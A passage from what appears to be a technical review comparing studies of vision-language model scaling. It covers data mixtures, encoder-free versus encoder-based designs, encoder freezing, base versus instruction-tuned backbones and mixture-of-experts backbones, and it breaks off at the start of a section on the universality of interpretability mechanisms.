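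This competition matters less as the model grows, but it declines at different rates for text and images. The exponent α is 0.34 for text and between 0.50 and 0.57 for images, depending on the published fit used. Making the model ten times larger therefore divides the capacity term by about 2.2 for text and by between 3 and 4 for images. This changes how much each type benefits from a larger share of the mixture, so the best mixture generally shifts. The direction of the shift depends on the other constants and on the number of training tokens.

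Khandelwal and colleagues apply the law to one example, a model with 120 billion total parameters and a budget of 15 trillion tokens. With all three data types given equal importance, the recommended mix is about 65% text, 17% images and 18% audio. One model size can't show whether the mix shifts with scale. The example is also far outside the fitted range, with 14 times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit and 100 times the largest number of tokens used in the fit.

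The law did predict losses well over a smaller increase in model size. For a 12.6B model and two runs that continued training 8.3B models, eight of nine predictions were within 2.6% of the measured loss. Predictions this accurate could still rank mixtures incorrectly, since the losses of two good mixtures may differ by less than 2.6%. None of these tests compared two mixtures at both a small and a large size.

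The law is also hard to apply to ordinary VLMs because half of the image data trains the model to generate images from captions. When Khandelwal and colleagues fitted image understanding separately, they found that text data helped it but interfered with image generation. A VLM that produces only text could therefore need a different data mixture from the one the combined law gives.

Their results on repeated images are more direct. At 457 million and 875 million parameters, two passes over 5 billion image tokens gave nearly the same loss as one pass over 10 billion different tokens. With larger models, fresh data was better, and the gap grew with size. The order does not reverse, but a team that tested only the smallest models would conclude that repeating images has almost no effect on loss. Other ties at small scale may also not hold in larger models, including MM1's finding that the type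 of compressing connector makes little difference.

### Larger models that fail where smaller ones succeed

Larger VLMs sometimes do worse than smaller ones from the same family. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, tested 19 models from four families on 29,386 questions and compared every pair of sizes within each family. They grouped the questions by topic or skill, and the smaller model came out ahead on at least five more questions than the larger one in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or about 3.6%.

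Some of the differences are large. On jigsaw questions, where the model picks the missing piece of a picture, the 4B version of Qwen3-VL scores 84% and the 32B version scores 62%. Many of the other cases could be due to chance, since only 133 of the 375 reach the usual 5% significance level, even before correcting for the number of comparisons.

These results compare one design at two sizes, so they cannot show whether design rankings reverse. A rival that scored 80% on jigsaws at 4B and 58% at 32B would have trailed Qwen3-VL by 4 points at both sizes. A rival that stayed at 80% would have overtaken Qwen3-VL and led by 18 points at 32B. Qwen3-VL's own drop would be the same in either case.

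## Whether size, training data, tuning or measurement causes the change

Two studies can disagree about a design for reasons other than model size. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) found encoder-free models slightly ahead of encoder-based models at small sizes, with the gap closing as the models grew. Brown and colleagues found encoder-free models behind at every size. The first study covers 0.3B to 4B active parameters and the second 0.6B to 6.4B. These ranges mostly overlap, so size is unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement.

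### Encoder-free against encoder-based models

Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models from scratch, some of them sparse. Their encoder-based models train a CLIP-style encoder from random weights together with the backbone, so neither these nor the encoder-free models benefit from earlier training. The data mixture uses MM1's proportions. They compared the designs by loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, averaged over held-out captions, interleaved documents and plain text.

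Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11% for both designs, and the fitted loss floor is 1.904 without an encoder and 1.891 with one. The two curves are so close that a small change in the training recipe could put either design ahead.

Brown and colleagues also trained both designs from scratch, but compared them mainly by their answers. They gave every model the same instruction tuning and averaged its scores on 16 visual question-answering benchmarks. The table shows some of the results.

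| Backbone | Encoder | Training compute (operations) | With encoder | Encoder-free | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | in proportion to backbone | 3.7 × 10²⁰ | 32.9 | 29.1 | 3.8 |
| 1B | in proportion to backbone | 7.3 × 10²⁰ | 36.3 | 31.0 | 5.3 |
| 1.7B | 0.4B | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 44.4 | 39.0 | 5.4 |
| 4B | 0.4B | 1.16 × 10²² | 51.9 | 48.4 | 3.5 |
| 6.4B | 0.4B | 1.56 × 10²² | 53.1 | 47.5 | 5.6 |
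| 6.4B | 1.7B | 1.56 × 10²² | 52.8 | 47.5 | 5.3 |

The rows differ in how long the models trained, so small differences between the gaps mean little. Still, the gap does not appear to be closing. Brown and colleagues fitted curves to models of five sizes and estimate that an encoder-free model needs about three times the compute to match an encoder-based one, regardless of backbone size. At 6.4B, the small encoder does as well as the large one, so the result doesn't depend on enlarging the encoder along with the backbone.

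Most of the encoder's advantage is in reading text and charts. At 1.7B, the model with an encoder leads the encoder-free model by 13 points on those benchmarks and by less than 1 point on knowledge questions. The encoder-free model is 1 point ahead on text-only benchmarks.

### Counting compute over a model's lifetime

Brown and colleagues match models by *lifetime compute*, the total compute used in all training stages before instruction tuning. To make the totals easier to interpret, they divide them by the compute a text-only model of the same size needs per token. A 1.7B backbone needs 1.17 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, so a budget of 1.04 × 10²² operations corresponds to about 889 billion text tokens.

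Nothing is pretrained in the encoder-free comparison, so lifetime compute is the compute of the joint training. The encoder uses some of this compute, so at 2.34 × 10²¹ operations, the 1.7B model with an encoder trains for 45,300 steps, about 5% fewer than a text-only model. The encoder-based models lead even though they train on somewhat less data than they could have without an encoder.

How compute is counted matters more when one of the encoders is pretrained. Brown and colleagues compared MetaCLIP, a CLIP-style encoder they pretrained, with an encoder trained from scratch alongside the backbone. The from-scratch encoder's lead grows from 1.5 points at 1.7B (49.0 to 47.5) to 4.7 at 4B (51.2 to 46.5), but model size may not be the only cause. Pretraining MetaCLIP took 1.54 × 10²¹ operations in both cases, which was 15% of the compute budget at 1.7B but 27% at 4B, where the total budget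 was smaller. Pretraining therefore left a smaller share of the 4B budget for multimodal training.

Chance may also have widened the gap at 4B by raising the score of the medium-sized encoder used in the comparison. That encoder scores 51.2, while a smaller from-scratch encoder scores 48.5 and a larger one 47.6 with the same budget. Doubling the compute raises the medium-sized encoder's score by only 0.7 points.

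Many teams can download a good encoder for free, so lifetime compute is the wrong basis for comparison for them. Brown and colleagues therefore also compared the two encoders at equal multimodal compute, excluding pretraining. At 1.7B, the from-scratch encoder scores 43.5 and MetaCLIP 43.2. More pretraining raised MetaCLIP's accuracy at classifying photographs but not its score in the finished VLM. MetaCLIP's pretraining used the same pool of images as the multimodal stage, so a public encoder trained on other data could still be worth using.

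### A low learning rate and an averaged loss

Brown and colleagues offer two main explanations for the earlier result. The first is that Shukor and colleagues trained the encoder at a much lower learning rate than the backbone. They tried a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of the backbone's rate, but never the full rate. The second is that the averaged loss could have hidden differences in visual ability.

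To test the first explanation, Brown and colleagues retrained their 0.6B and 1B models with a slower encoder. They also varied the captions, because their main experiments used captions rewritten by another VLM, while the earlier study used web captions. The table gives the 1B results at the larger of two training budgets. Losses are comparable only within a column.

| Design | Loss, rewritten captions | Score, rewritten captions | Loss, web captions | Score, web captions |
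|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder at full learning rate | 1.096 | 36.3 | 2.826 | 35.5 |
| Encoder at a tenth | 1.211 | 32.8 | not run | not run |
| Encoder at a hundredth | 1.230 | 31.2 | 3.167 | 28.5 |
| Encoder-free | 1.243 | 31.0 | 3.126 | 27.3 |

With rewritten captions, the encoder's lead in benchmark score falls from 5.3 points at the full learning rate to 1.8 at a tenth of that rate and 0.2 at a hundredth. Lowering the learning rate can therefore remove almost all of the lead at a fixed model size.

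In the web-caption results, the ranking of the two models depends on the measure. When the encoder is trained at a hundredth of the learning rate, the encoder-free model has a caption loss 0.04 lower than the model with the encoder, but scores 1.2 points lower on question answering.

Averaging the loss over several kinds of data makes a difference in visual performance harder to see. If two models predict text and interleaved documents equally well, averaging their loss over these two and captions divides any difference in caption loss by three. In one comparison at 1.7B, two designs had the same average loss, but the encoder-based model scored 4.8 points higher on visual questions.

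### What the explanation leaves open

The learning-rate explanation is convincing for Brown and colleagues' own models but less certain for the earlier ones. In their 1B runs, a tenth of the full rate works better than a hundredth. They treat a hundredth as the best setting from the earlier study's search, which also included a tenth. If a hundredth was best there, the earlier encoders responded differently to the learning rate, perhaps because of the optimizer or the data, and the full rate might not have helped them as much.

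It is also unclear why the gap closed with size in the earlier study. Brown and colleagues retrained models at only two neighbouring sizes, which is too few to establish a trend. With the encoder at a hundredth of the learning rate, its advantage in caption loss disappears at 0.6B, but a lead of 0.013 remains at 1B. This weakly suggests that larger models may cope better with a badly tuned encoder. Retraining at 3B or 4B with the same low encoder learning rate would test this.

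Interleaved documents are another untested difference. They made up 45% of the earlier training mixture. Shukor and colleagues found that encoder-free models compared more favourably when the share of interleaved documents and text went up. Brown and colleagues trained only on captioned images and text, and say the effect of interleaved data remains an open question.

Higher image resolution can also close the gap. Brown and colleagues gave an encoder-free 1.7B model 640 × 640 pixel images and a four-layer network to compress image patches. It scored 40.2, the same as an encoder-based model given 224 × 224 pixel images, and both used 256 visual tokens. The compressing network did not help when the training images were 224 pixels wide. The comparison between the two models is uneven because the encoder-based model was not given the larger images, but it shows that equal token counts do not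 guarantee equal visual information.

Benchmark results are a better guide than averaged loss for someone building a VLM, so the evidence currently favours keeping an encoder at sizes up to 6.4B. The earlier study's apparent trend towards equality is weak evidence about larger models, because tuning and measurement could have produced much of it.

### Whether to update the vision encoder

Karamcheti and colleagues' 7B models became much worse at drawing boxes around objects when training updated the vision encoder. McKinzie and colleagues produced competitive MM1 models, with backbones of up to 30B, by updating every component for about 400 billion tokens. But they did not pretrain a matching 30B model with a frozen encoder, so these results don't show that updating the encoder hurts small models and helps large ones.

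Brown and colleagues made the direct comparison with a 1.7B backbone, which is smaller than any in the Prismatic study. Both versions started from the same pretrained MetaCLIP encoder and used the same lifetime compute.

| Benchmarks | Encoder updated | Encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|
| All visual questions | 47.5 | 45.5 |
| General | 59.4 | 56.5 |
| Knowledge | 40.3 | 40.0 |
| Text and charts | 40.3 | 36.6 |
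| Vision-centric (such as spatial relations) | 50.2 | 48.8 |
| Text-only benchmarks | 54.7 | 55.1 |

Updating the encoder improves the visual average by 2 points, with the largest gains on text and charts, even though the frozen version had slightly more data. A frozen encoder needs no backward pass, the part of training that computes how to change the weights, so it uses a third as much computation and leaves room for more tokens.

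This result rules out the idea that updating the encoder helps only when the backbone is large. The amount of data is a more plausible cause. By rough arithmetic, the 1.7B model with the updated encoder trained on about 720 billion tokens, including about 670 million images. The Prismatic instruction data had about a thousandth as many images. An encoder that adapts to a small data set may lose general abilities it learned in pretraining, while hundreds of millions of images give it enough variety to keep or replace them.

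Besides data volume, the studies differ in training order. Karamcheti and colleagues attached the encoder to a finished language model, whereas Brown and colleagues trained the backbone from scratch with the encoder attached. In another 1.7B experiment, Brown and colleagues kept the total number of image examples fixed and varied only when they first appeared. Models that saw images from the start scored 42.5, those that began a quarter of the way through scored 35.0, and those that began three quarters of the way through scored 34.4. Timing alone can therefore lower the score by more than 7 points, although this experiment doesn't test freezing because its models used an encoder trained from scratch.

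Some of the conflict may also come from measuring different skills. The Prismatic models declined most at drawing bounding boxes, which none of the 16 benchmarks in Brown and colleagues' average requires. A model could lose this ability and still do well on all of them.

The learning rate is a less likely cause, at least with plenty of data. Updating the pretrained MetaCLIP encoder at a tenth of the usual rate gave an average score of 43.1, against 43.2 at the full rate. At the lower rate, the encoder scored 3.7 points lower on text and charts but higher on knowledge and vision-centric questions. The same reduction lowered the from-scratch encoder's average by 3.5 points at 1B, presumably because an untrained encoder has far more to learn. With much less data, though, Laurençon and colleagues found full training unstable even at low rates.

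Image resolution also affects whether updating the encoder helps. In MM1's fine-tuning runs, updating it hurt performance with small images and improved it with large ones. The Prismatic study used only small images.

These results make data volume, training stage and resolution better explanations than backbone size. They don't show which of the three matters most, because the studies changed several at once. A direct test would train frozen and updated versions of one 7B model on the Prismatic data, then on ten and a hundred times as much, with the same resolution and starting weights.

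*What Transfers from Text to Vision?*, a larger study of language backbones, includes models of up to 72B parameters. It does not help with this question because its training recipe describes the second stage as updating the full model, but the paper elsewhere describes the vision encoder as frozen.

### Base and instruction-tuned backbones

Researchers from Meituan and Tsinghua University trained over 150 VLMs on 34 language model backbones, using the same visual components and training data, and found that parameter count predicts results poorly across model families. For example, Llama-3.2-3B and Falcon3-3B are almost the same size, but their losses follow different paths during multimodal training. Replacing parameter count with a measure of text ability reduced the average error in predicting the loss of these two families from 0.038 to 0.009.

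The measure, S, combines scores on 40 text benchmarks into one number. It runs from about −0.37 to 0.34 for the backbones of up to 8B and is above 0.6 for the 72B ones. The team then models average accuracy on visual benchmarks as

P = ÂS + (B₀ − BₘS) ln D + P₀

where D is the amount of multimodal training data in billions of tokens. Â measures how much text ability carries over to visual tasks. The term in brackets is the benefit from more data, and a positive Bₘ means that stronger backbones gain less from it. P₀ is a constant. Accuracy here is a fraction, so 0.01 is one percentage point.

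Suppose two backbones share all the constants and differ only in text ability, S₁ and S₂. Subtracting one prediction from the other gives

P₁ − P₂ = (S₁ − S₂)(Â − Bₘ ln D)

The gap is zero when ln D = Â/Bₘ. The ranking of the backbones would reverse at that amount of data, regardless of S. The last column below is calculated from the published constants.

| Backbones in the fit | Â | Bₘ | Â/Bₘ | Data at the swap |
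|---|---|---|---|---|
| All base | 0.212 | 0.0078 | 27.2 | 6 × 10²⁰ tokens |
| All instruction-tuned | 0.254 | 0.0104 | 24.4 | 4 × 10¹⁹ tokens |
| Falcon3 | 0.288 | 0.0133 | 21.7 | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ tokens |
| Qwen3 | 0.246 | 0.0219 | 11.2 | 75 trillion tokens |
| Llama | 0.361 | 0.0455 | 7.9 | 2.8 trillion tokens |
| Gemma | 0.324 | 0.0451 | 7.2 | 1.3 trillion tokens |

For base models as a group, the law predicts that the gap will narrow, but the swap is too far away to ever happen. Two base backbones that differ by 0.3 in text ability would be 5.8 points apart after 12.5 billion tokens and 4.4 points apart after 4.1 trillion, the amount used for Qwen2.5-VL.

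Large training runs could reach the Llama and Gemma figures, but each figure rests on only four backbones. The figures also imply that the weaker backbone eventually performs better, which is hard to believe. Real accuracy levels off, but a straight line in ln D has no ceiling, so fitting a curve that levels off could remove the crossing.

The evidence for Bₘ, the term that makes the lines cross, is also weak. For backbones of up to 8B, leaving it out raises the average prediction error only from 1.259 to 1.266 points. At 72B, the error rises slightly more, from 2.06 to 2.37 for the base model and from 0.39 to 0.48 for the instruction-tuned one.

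### When a base backbone overtakes its instruction-tuned version

Base and instruction-tuned backbones have different constants, so the point where they swap depends on all of them. Write b for base, i for instruction-tuned, and B̂ for B₀ − BₘS. Setting the two predictions equal gives

ln D = [(ÂᵢSᵢ + P₀ᵢ) − (Â_b S_b + P₀_b)] / (B̂_b − B̂ᵢ)

The numerator is the instruction-tuned backbone's lead at 1 billion tokens, where ln D is zero. The denominator is how quickly the base backbone catches up. The study doesn't report the values of P₀, so its group constants alone are not enough to calculate the swap.

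On average, base backbones catch up slowly. The mean of B̂ is 0.0161 for base backbones and 0.0147 for instruction-tuned ones, so each doubling of the data gains the base backbone about 0.1 points on the instruction-tuned one. Making up a deficit of 1 point would take over a thousand times as much data. The average error of the fits is 1.33 points for base backbones and 1.11 for instruction-tuned ones, much larger than the effect of a doubling.

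The team also fitted separate lines to matched pairs of backbones, and the results vary widely.

| Pair | Extra gain of the base version each time ln D rises by 1 (points) | Data at the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | +0.83 | 85 billion tokens |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.90 | 235 billion tokens |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +1.12 | 588 billion tokens |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.08 | base already ahead |
| Falcon3-3B | +0.02 | too far away to be meaningful |
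| Falcon3-10B | −0.10 | none, because the instruction-tuned version gains faster |

Among all the pairs in which the base version gains faster, the median swap comes at about 141 billion tokens. These estimates are probably extrapolations, since the study's batch-size experiments ran to about 50 billion tokens. If the main runs were about as long, none of the swaps in the table happened during training.

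The first three pairs show how a data effect could be mistaken for a size effect. According to the fitted lines, after 150 billion tokens the base version is ahead at 1B and the instruction-tuned version is ahead at 9B and 30B. A researcher who tested only that amount of data would see the ranking reverse with size. After 600 billion tokens, however, the base version would be ahead in all three pairs. The pairs also come from different model families, so even the order in which they change ranking may have little to do with size.

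In their Prismatic study, Karamcheti and colleagues found no clear difference between base and instruction-tuned backbones at 7B and 13B. Their instruction data is roughly 0.4 billion visual tokens, about a thirtieth of the smallest amount for which the Meituan and Tsinghua team reports its 72B predictions. If the fitted lines held at such small amounts, the instruction-tuned version would be clearly ahead in most of the pairs whose lines cross. The Prismatic results show no such lead, which suggests that the lines don't hold with so little data.

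The 72B models are the hardest test of the law. The team fitted it to smaller backbones and predicted the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B after 12.5 billion tokens. The predictions were off by 1.92 points for the base version and 0.70 for the instruction-tuned one. They are accurate enough to help decide whether a 72B backbone is worth its cost, but less helpful for choosing between the two versions. The predicted gap between the versions is off by 1.2 points if both errors go in the same direction and by 2.6 if they don't.

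Tuning could also affect these comparisons, because the main experiments use a batch size of 512 for every backbone. In separate runs on five backbones, the best batch size rose with text ability and with the amount of data. The shared setting may therefore have held back the stronger backbones, particularly late in training, when the law predicts that they gain less from more data.

The measured benefit of more data also depends on the choice of benchmarks. When the team fitted the law to each type of task separately, ten times as much data added about 6 points on document tasks but only 1.7 on a group of benchmarks that includes tests for hallucination. An average with more document tasks would therefore show a larger gain from additional data.

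### A test that could separate the causes

An experiment could separate the effects of backbone size and data volume by training models with each of two design options at every combination of several sizes and volumes. Size is a likely cause if the better option changes with backbone size while data volume is fixed, and data volume is a likely cause if the better option changes with it while the backbone is fixed. The better option could also depend on a combination of the two, as it seems to for the base and instruction-tuned pairs.

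Freezing the vision encoder would be a good design choice to test first, because it had a large effect in the Prismatic study and later work clearly conflicts with that result. The backbones should come from one model family and have similar text training, and every model should use the same images at the same resolution. The researchers should report separate scores for box-drawing, text-reading and other skills alongside the average, which could hide a reversal on its own.

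Karamcheti and colleagues trained a 7B model in under 9 hours on eight A100 processors, or at most 72 A100-hours. The single-run estimates below are calculated from that figure, not measured. They assume that it covers one pass over the instruction data and that compute rises in proportion to parameters and data.

| Backbone | Prismatic data (A100-hours) | 4 times the data | 16 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
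| 3B | 31 | 123 | 494 |
| 7B | 72 | 288 | 1,152 |
| 30B | 309 | 1,234 | 4,937 |
| 70B | 720 | 2,880 | 11,520 |

One run of each kind takes 23,760 A100-hours. Testing two options with three random seeds each would take 72 runs and about 142,600 A100-hours. Trying five learning rates for each option at every size, using the smallest data set, would add 40 runs and 11,300 A100-hours. The total is about 154,000 A100-hours, or 25 days on 256 A100s. Without the 70B models, the total would be about 56,000 A100-hours.

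The proposed test is large but not unrealistic. The Meituan and Tsinghua team reports using 25,000 GPU-days, or 600,000 GPU-hours, on a newer type of processor. The test could take more GPU time than estimated, because very large models spend time passing data between processors and an updated encoder needs more computation than a frozen one.

Three seeds would be enough to detect moderate effects. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, one option's advantage at a given size, averaged over the three data volumes, would have a standard error of about 0.5 points. The change in that advantage between two sizes would have a standard error of about 0.7 points, so a shift of 1.5 points or more would be detectable. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the shift would have to be at least 3 points.

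The learning-rate search is the weakest part of this plan because the best rate on the smallest data set may not suit runs 16 times as long. Repeating the search on the largest data set would take about 181,000 A100-hours, more than all the other runs combined. Repeating it there for only the 3B and 7B models would take about 16,500 A100-hours, and the search could be extended to the larger models if the best rate changes.

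## Whether mixture-of-experts backbones change the ranking

Most of the comparisons so far used dense backbones, but some of the largest recent VLMs, including the biggest Qwen3-VL, have mixture-of-experts (MoE) backbones. An MoE backbone usually beats a dense one with the same number of active parameters, but that doesn't establish whether the same encoder, connector or fusion method works best on both. Searches of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study that tests this directly.

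### Why sparsity could matter

An MoE backbone can be measured by its total parameters or by those active for each token, and design advice may depend on which measure is used. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses an MoE model with 13.5 billion total parameters, of which 1.5 billion are active for each token. Its SigLIP 2 encoder has about 0.4 billion parameters, which is 27% of the active size but 3% of the total. If the best encoder size grows with the backbone, as Tian and colleagues found, sizing the encoder by total parameters would give a much larger encoder than sizing it by active parameters.

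Experts can also specialise in images or text. Brown and colleagues enlarged a dense encoder-free backbone by 0.4 billion parameters, the size of the missing encoder, and its average score on visual questions did not improve. Adding modules that process only image tokens to the backbone's earliest layers worked about as well as an encoder. A router could create similar capacity by sending image tokens to particular experts, so removing the encoder might lower an MoE model's performance less than a dense model's.

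The best balance between parameters and training data may also shift. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026), which concerns text models, describes traditional dense scaling laws as inapplicable when the numbers of total and active parameters differ.

### How a sparse model should use more compute

Shukor and colleagues trained sparse encoder-free models from scratch alongside their dense ones. The sparse models have eight experts, and the router sends each token to one of them. They range from about 0.3 to 3.4 billion active parameters, trained on up to 600 billion tokens. For each type of backbone, the team fitted

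loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. With compute fixed at C = 6ND, the loss is lowest when

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

The fitted α is 0.301 for dense models and 0.710 for sparse ones, while β is similar, at 0.335 and 0.372. A larger α means that the penalty for having too few parameters shrinks faster as the model grows, so more of any extra compute should go to data. The published exponents are 0.526 for parameters and 0.473 for tokens in dense models, and 0.361 and 0.656 in sparse ones. A tenfold rise in compute therefore has these effects:

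| Backbone | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | × 3.4 | × 3.0 | × 0.9 |
| Sparse | × 2.3 | × 4.5 | × 2.0 |

(The sparse exponents add up to slightly more than 1, so the two increases multiply to 10.4 instead of 10.)

Suppose a model with 1 billion active parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, is well balanced for its compute budget. With ten times the compute, the dense version should grow to about 3.4 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, and the sparse version to 2.3 billion active parameters and 450 billion tokens. A design ranking that depends on data volume could then change even if sparsity has no direct effect on it. Whether to freeze the encoder is a likely example, since the conflicting results on freezing seem to come more from differences in data than in backbone size.

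The size of this shift is uncertain. The sparse parameter exponent is only 0.165 lower than the dense one, which had a standard deviation of 0.088 when Shukor and colleagues refitted the dense law to resampled sets of runs. They also tried only one MoE configuration and say that others may behave differently.

### How much MoE helps

At equal active parameters, Shukor and colleagues' sparse models reach a clearly lower loss than their dense ones, but the gap shrinks as the models grow. Their fitted curves for the best loss at each compute budget C are 29.574/C^0.049 for dense models and 26.287/C^0.047 for sparse ones. If extended far enough, the curves cross, and dense models have the lower loss beyond that point. However, the exponents are so close that rounding them to three decimals can move the crossing by more than ten orders of magnitude, so we can't tell from these curves whether dense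 models eventually catch up.

Shukor and colleagues also compared learned routing with routing fixed by modality, in which one feed-forward block processes all image tokens and another all text tokens. Learned routing gave a significantly lower loss on both captions and interleaved documents. Part of the gain may come from capacity, because the fixed design appears to have two experts while the learned one has eight.

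Tong and colleagues found the same advantage for learned routing. Replacing separate text and image blocks with an MoE lowered their model's text perplexity (a measure of error in predicting text) from 15.06 to 12.49 at the same compute. Again, the MoE has far more total parameters, 13.5 billion in the standard version against 2.3 billion. In another test, they reserved one expert for text and one for images and let the router assign the rest. Perplexity was 14.785, against 14.802 with no reserved experts, so reserving a few experts does no harm and may help slightly.

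### Whether images need more data than text

Tong and colleagues trained their models from scratch to predict text and generate images, on a mixture that included video and captioned images. They used an equal-compute (IsoFLOP) analysis to find the best balance of parameters and data. For each compute budget, they trained models of several sizes, giving the smaller ones more tokens so that every run used the same compute. A curve through the resulting losses shows the best size for that budget, and repeating this at several budgets shows how the best size grows with compute. The MoE models in this analysis have 16 times as many experts as are active for each token.

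| Task | Dense: parameters | Dense: tokens | MoE: active parameters | MoE: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | C^0.47 | C^0.53 | C^0.41 | C^0.59 |
| Images | C^0.37 | C^0.63 | C^0.36 | C^0.64 |

In a dense model, ten times the compute requires 3.4 times as much text but 4.3 times as much image data. For a model with N parameters, the image data required grows as N^(0.63/0.37), or about N^1.70, and the text as N^(0.53/0.47), or about N^1.13. Going from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters therefore raises the required ratio of image data to text about 14-fold. With the MoE exponents, the ratio rises about 5-fold for a hundredfold increase in active parameters.

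MoE reduces the asymmetry, and almost all of the reduction comes from text needing more data. The image exponents and image quality barely change. At 10²¹ operations, text perplexity is 13.3 for the dense model and 12.3 for the MoE. Their scores on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, are 39.3 and 39.2.

These results may not apply to ordinary VLMs, because the image exponents describe how well a model *generates* images. For Shukor and colleagues' dense encoder-free models, which produce only text, the parameter exponents are almost the same for captions (0.520) and plain text (0.525). *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, a study from Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences of MoE models that also produce only text, finds the opposite of the image-generation results, with the backbone needing to grow faster for multimodal data than for text. Its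 parameter exponent is about 0.42 for text, 0.46 for multimodal data with an encoder, and 0.57 without one. Image generation could explain the difference, although the studies also differ in data and in how they count compute.

### Options tested on both kinds of backbone

A team can treat MoE as one of the options to rank, or as a setting in which to rank other options. Testing whether MoE changes the ranking of two other options takes four models, because the team has to train each option on both a dense and an MoE backbone. Shukor and colleagues trained three of the four when they compared models with and without an encoder. The table gives average scores after instruction tuning for models with about 1.5 billion active parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens.

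| Design | Dense | MoE |
|---|---|---|
| With encoder | 46.8 | not trained |
| Encoder-free | 47.6 | 48.2 |

The bottom row shows a small gain from MoE, and the left column shows a small advantage from leaving out the encoder, but neither result is enough to predict the missing score. An encoder might add little to an MoE model whose experts already specialise in images, or it might free those experts for other work. MM1 leaves a similar gap because its MoE models all use the same encoder and connector. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* uses a dense baseline and tests MoE only as an option.

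Tong and colleagues come closest to a full test of encoders. Without MoE, SigLIP 2 beat FLUX.1's autoencoder, which compresses pictures for an image generator, at both answering visual questions and generating images. They then trained MoE models with each encoder and increased the total number of experts from 32 to 1,008, keeping 16 active. Text loss kept falling with both encoders, but image-generation loss levelled off with FLUX.1 and kept falling with SigLIP 2.

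SigLIP 2's advantage in image generation seems to survive on an MoE backbone and may grow. Tong and colleagues judged these MoE models on text and image generation, so we can't tell whether the ranking holds for visual questions. The backbone without MoE already had separate feed-forward blocks for text and images, so it was partly specialised.

In the same experiments, the effect of one training choice depends on how the MoE backbone is built. An image generator can learn to predict the clean image directly or the direction from noise towards it. With FLUX.1, predicting the clean image made text perplexity rise sharply as the experts became smaller and more numerous, while predicting the direction did not. With SigLIP 2, predicting the clean image was consistently better for image generation. A prediction target chosen with a few large experts could therefore be a poor choice with many small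 ones.

Zhang and colleagues compared dynamic and static image splitting in MM1.5 models with both dense and MoE backbones. Dynamic splitting did better on text-heavy images with both, but it clearly improved RefCOCO scores only with MoE. The backbone type can therefore change the size of an effect considerably, but it did not change the ranking on text-heavy images.

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* partly tests whether an MoE backbone changes the ranking of training choices. Its preferred data mixture performed best on both the small model and the MoE model, but introducing images later, after a longer text-only phase, improved language scores in the small models and lowered them in the MoE models.

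The amount of text explains this change better than sparsity does. The small runs had a fixed total of 1 trillion tokens, so delaying images replaced image data with text. A model that saw images from the start received 500 billion text tokens, while one that first saw images after 800 billion tokens received 900 billion text tokens. In the MoE runs, the late model saw as many image tokens as the early one, all in the last 40% of training, so it gained no extra text.

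Work on text models has a similar gap. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* notes that most MoE scaling studies keep the attention and dense layers fixed and vary only the MoE parts.

### Encoder-free models on an MoE backbone

The best available evidence on whether MoE changes the value of an encoder comes from comparing separate studies. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* trained models with and without an encoder on 11 MoE backbones, with 1.1 to 44 billion total parameters and 71 million to 2.4 billion active parameters. Every model with an encoder uses the same size of pretrained SigLIP 2, which is updated during training.

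The encoder-free models have a higher multimodal loss at every measured compute budget. At the largest budget used in the fit, they need about 1.6 times the compute to match the models with an encoder. But their loss falls faster as compute increases, and the fitted curves cross at about 6 × 10²¹ operations, with an 80% interval from 4.2 × 10²¹ to 1.0 × 10²². When models train on five times the compute-optimal amount of data, the estimated crossing point doubles to 1.2 × 10²² operations.

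The crossing is an extrapolation, and it depends on the form of the curves:

loss = E + K/C^γ

Both designs share the same floor E, so the one with the larger γ must eventually perform better. If the encoder-free models had a slightly higher floor, the curves might never cross. The gap also closes at different rates for different tasks. It is already small for science and mathematics questions but still large for captioning and reading text in images.

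Brown and colleagues got different results with dense models. Their 6.4B models used more than twice the compute of the predicted crossing point, and the encoder-free one still clearly trailed on visual questions. Taken at face value, the model with an encoder is still ahead on a dense backbone at a compute budget where it should already have fallen behind on an MoE backbone.

That comparison is between a measured benchmark score and a predicted loss, and the two studies also used different encoders. Brown and colleagues trained theirs from scratch and counted the compute, whereas the MoE study started from SigLIP 2 and left out the compute used to pretrain it. By the 6ND rule, training a 0.4B SigLIP 2 encoder on 10 trillion image tokens takes about 2.4 × 10²² operations, four times the compute at the predicted crossing. Including it would make the encoder-free models look much better in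 the MoE study.

The dense studies also disagree with each other. Shukor and colleagues found little difference between dense models with and without an encoder, while Brown and colleagues found a threefold difference in compute. The MoE result of 1.6 lies between these findings, so it is not evidence that sparsity changes the ranking. Training dense backbones with the MoE study's encoder, data and loss would show whether encoder-free models catch up sooner because of sparsity.

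## What a reversal would mean for claims about universal mechanisms

Interpretability researchers who find the same mechanism in every variant of a controlled suite may conclude that it is universal, meaning that VLMs in general have it. That conclusion includes larger models even if every variant has a 7B backbone.

A reversal in design rankings would show that small variants can mislead researchers about the scores of larger models. It is less obvious whether small variants would also mislead them about mechanisms.

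### Where the idea of universality comes from

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims about neural networks in *Zoom In*. The third was that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". They define a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations (the values its neurons produce for an input), and a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them. They called the claims deliberately speculative and compared them with three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, one of which was badly wrong.

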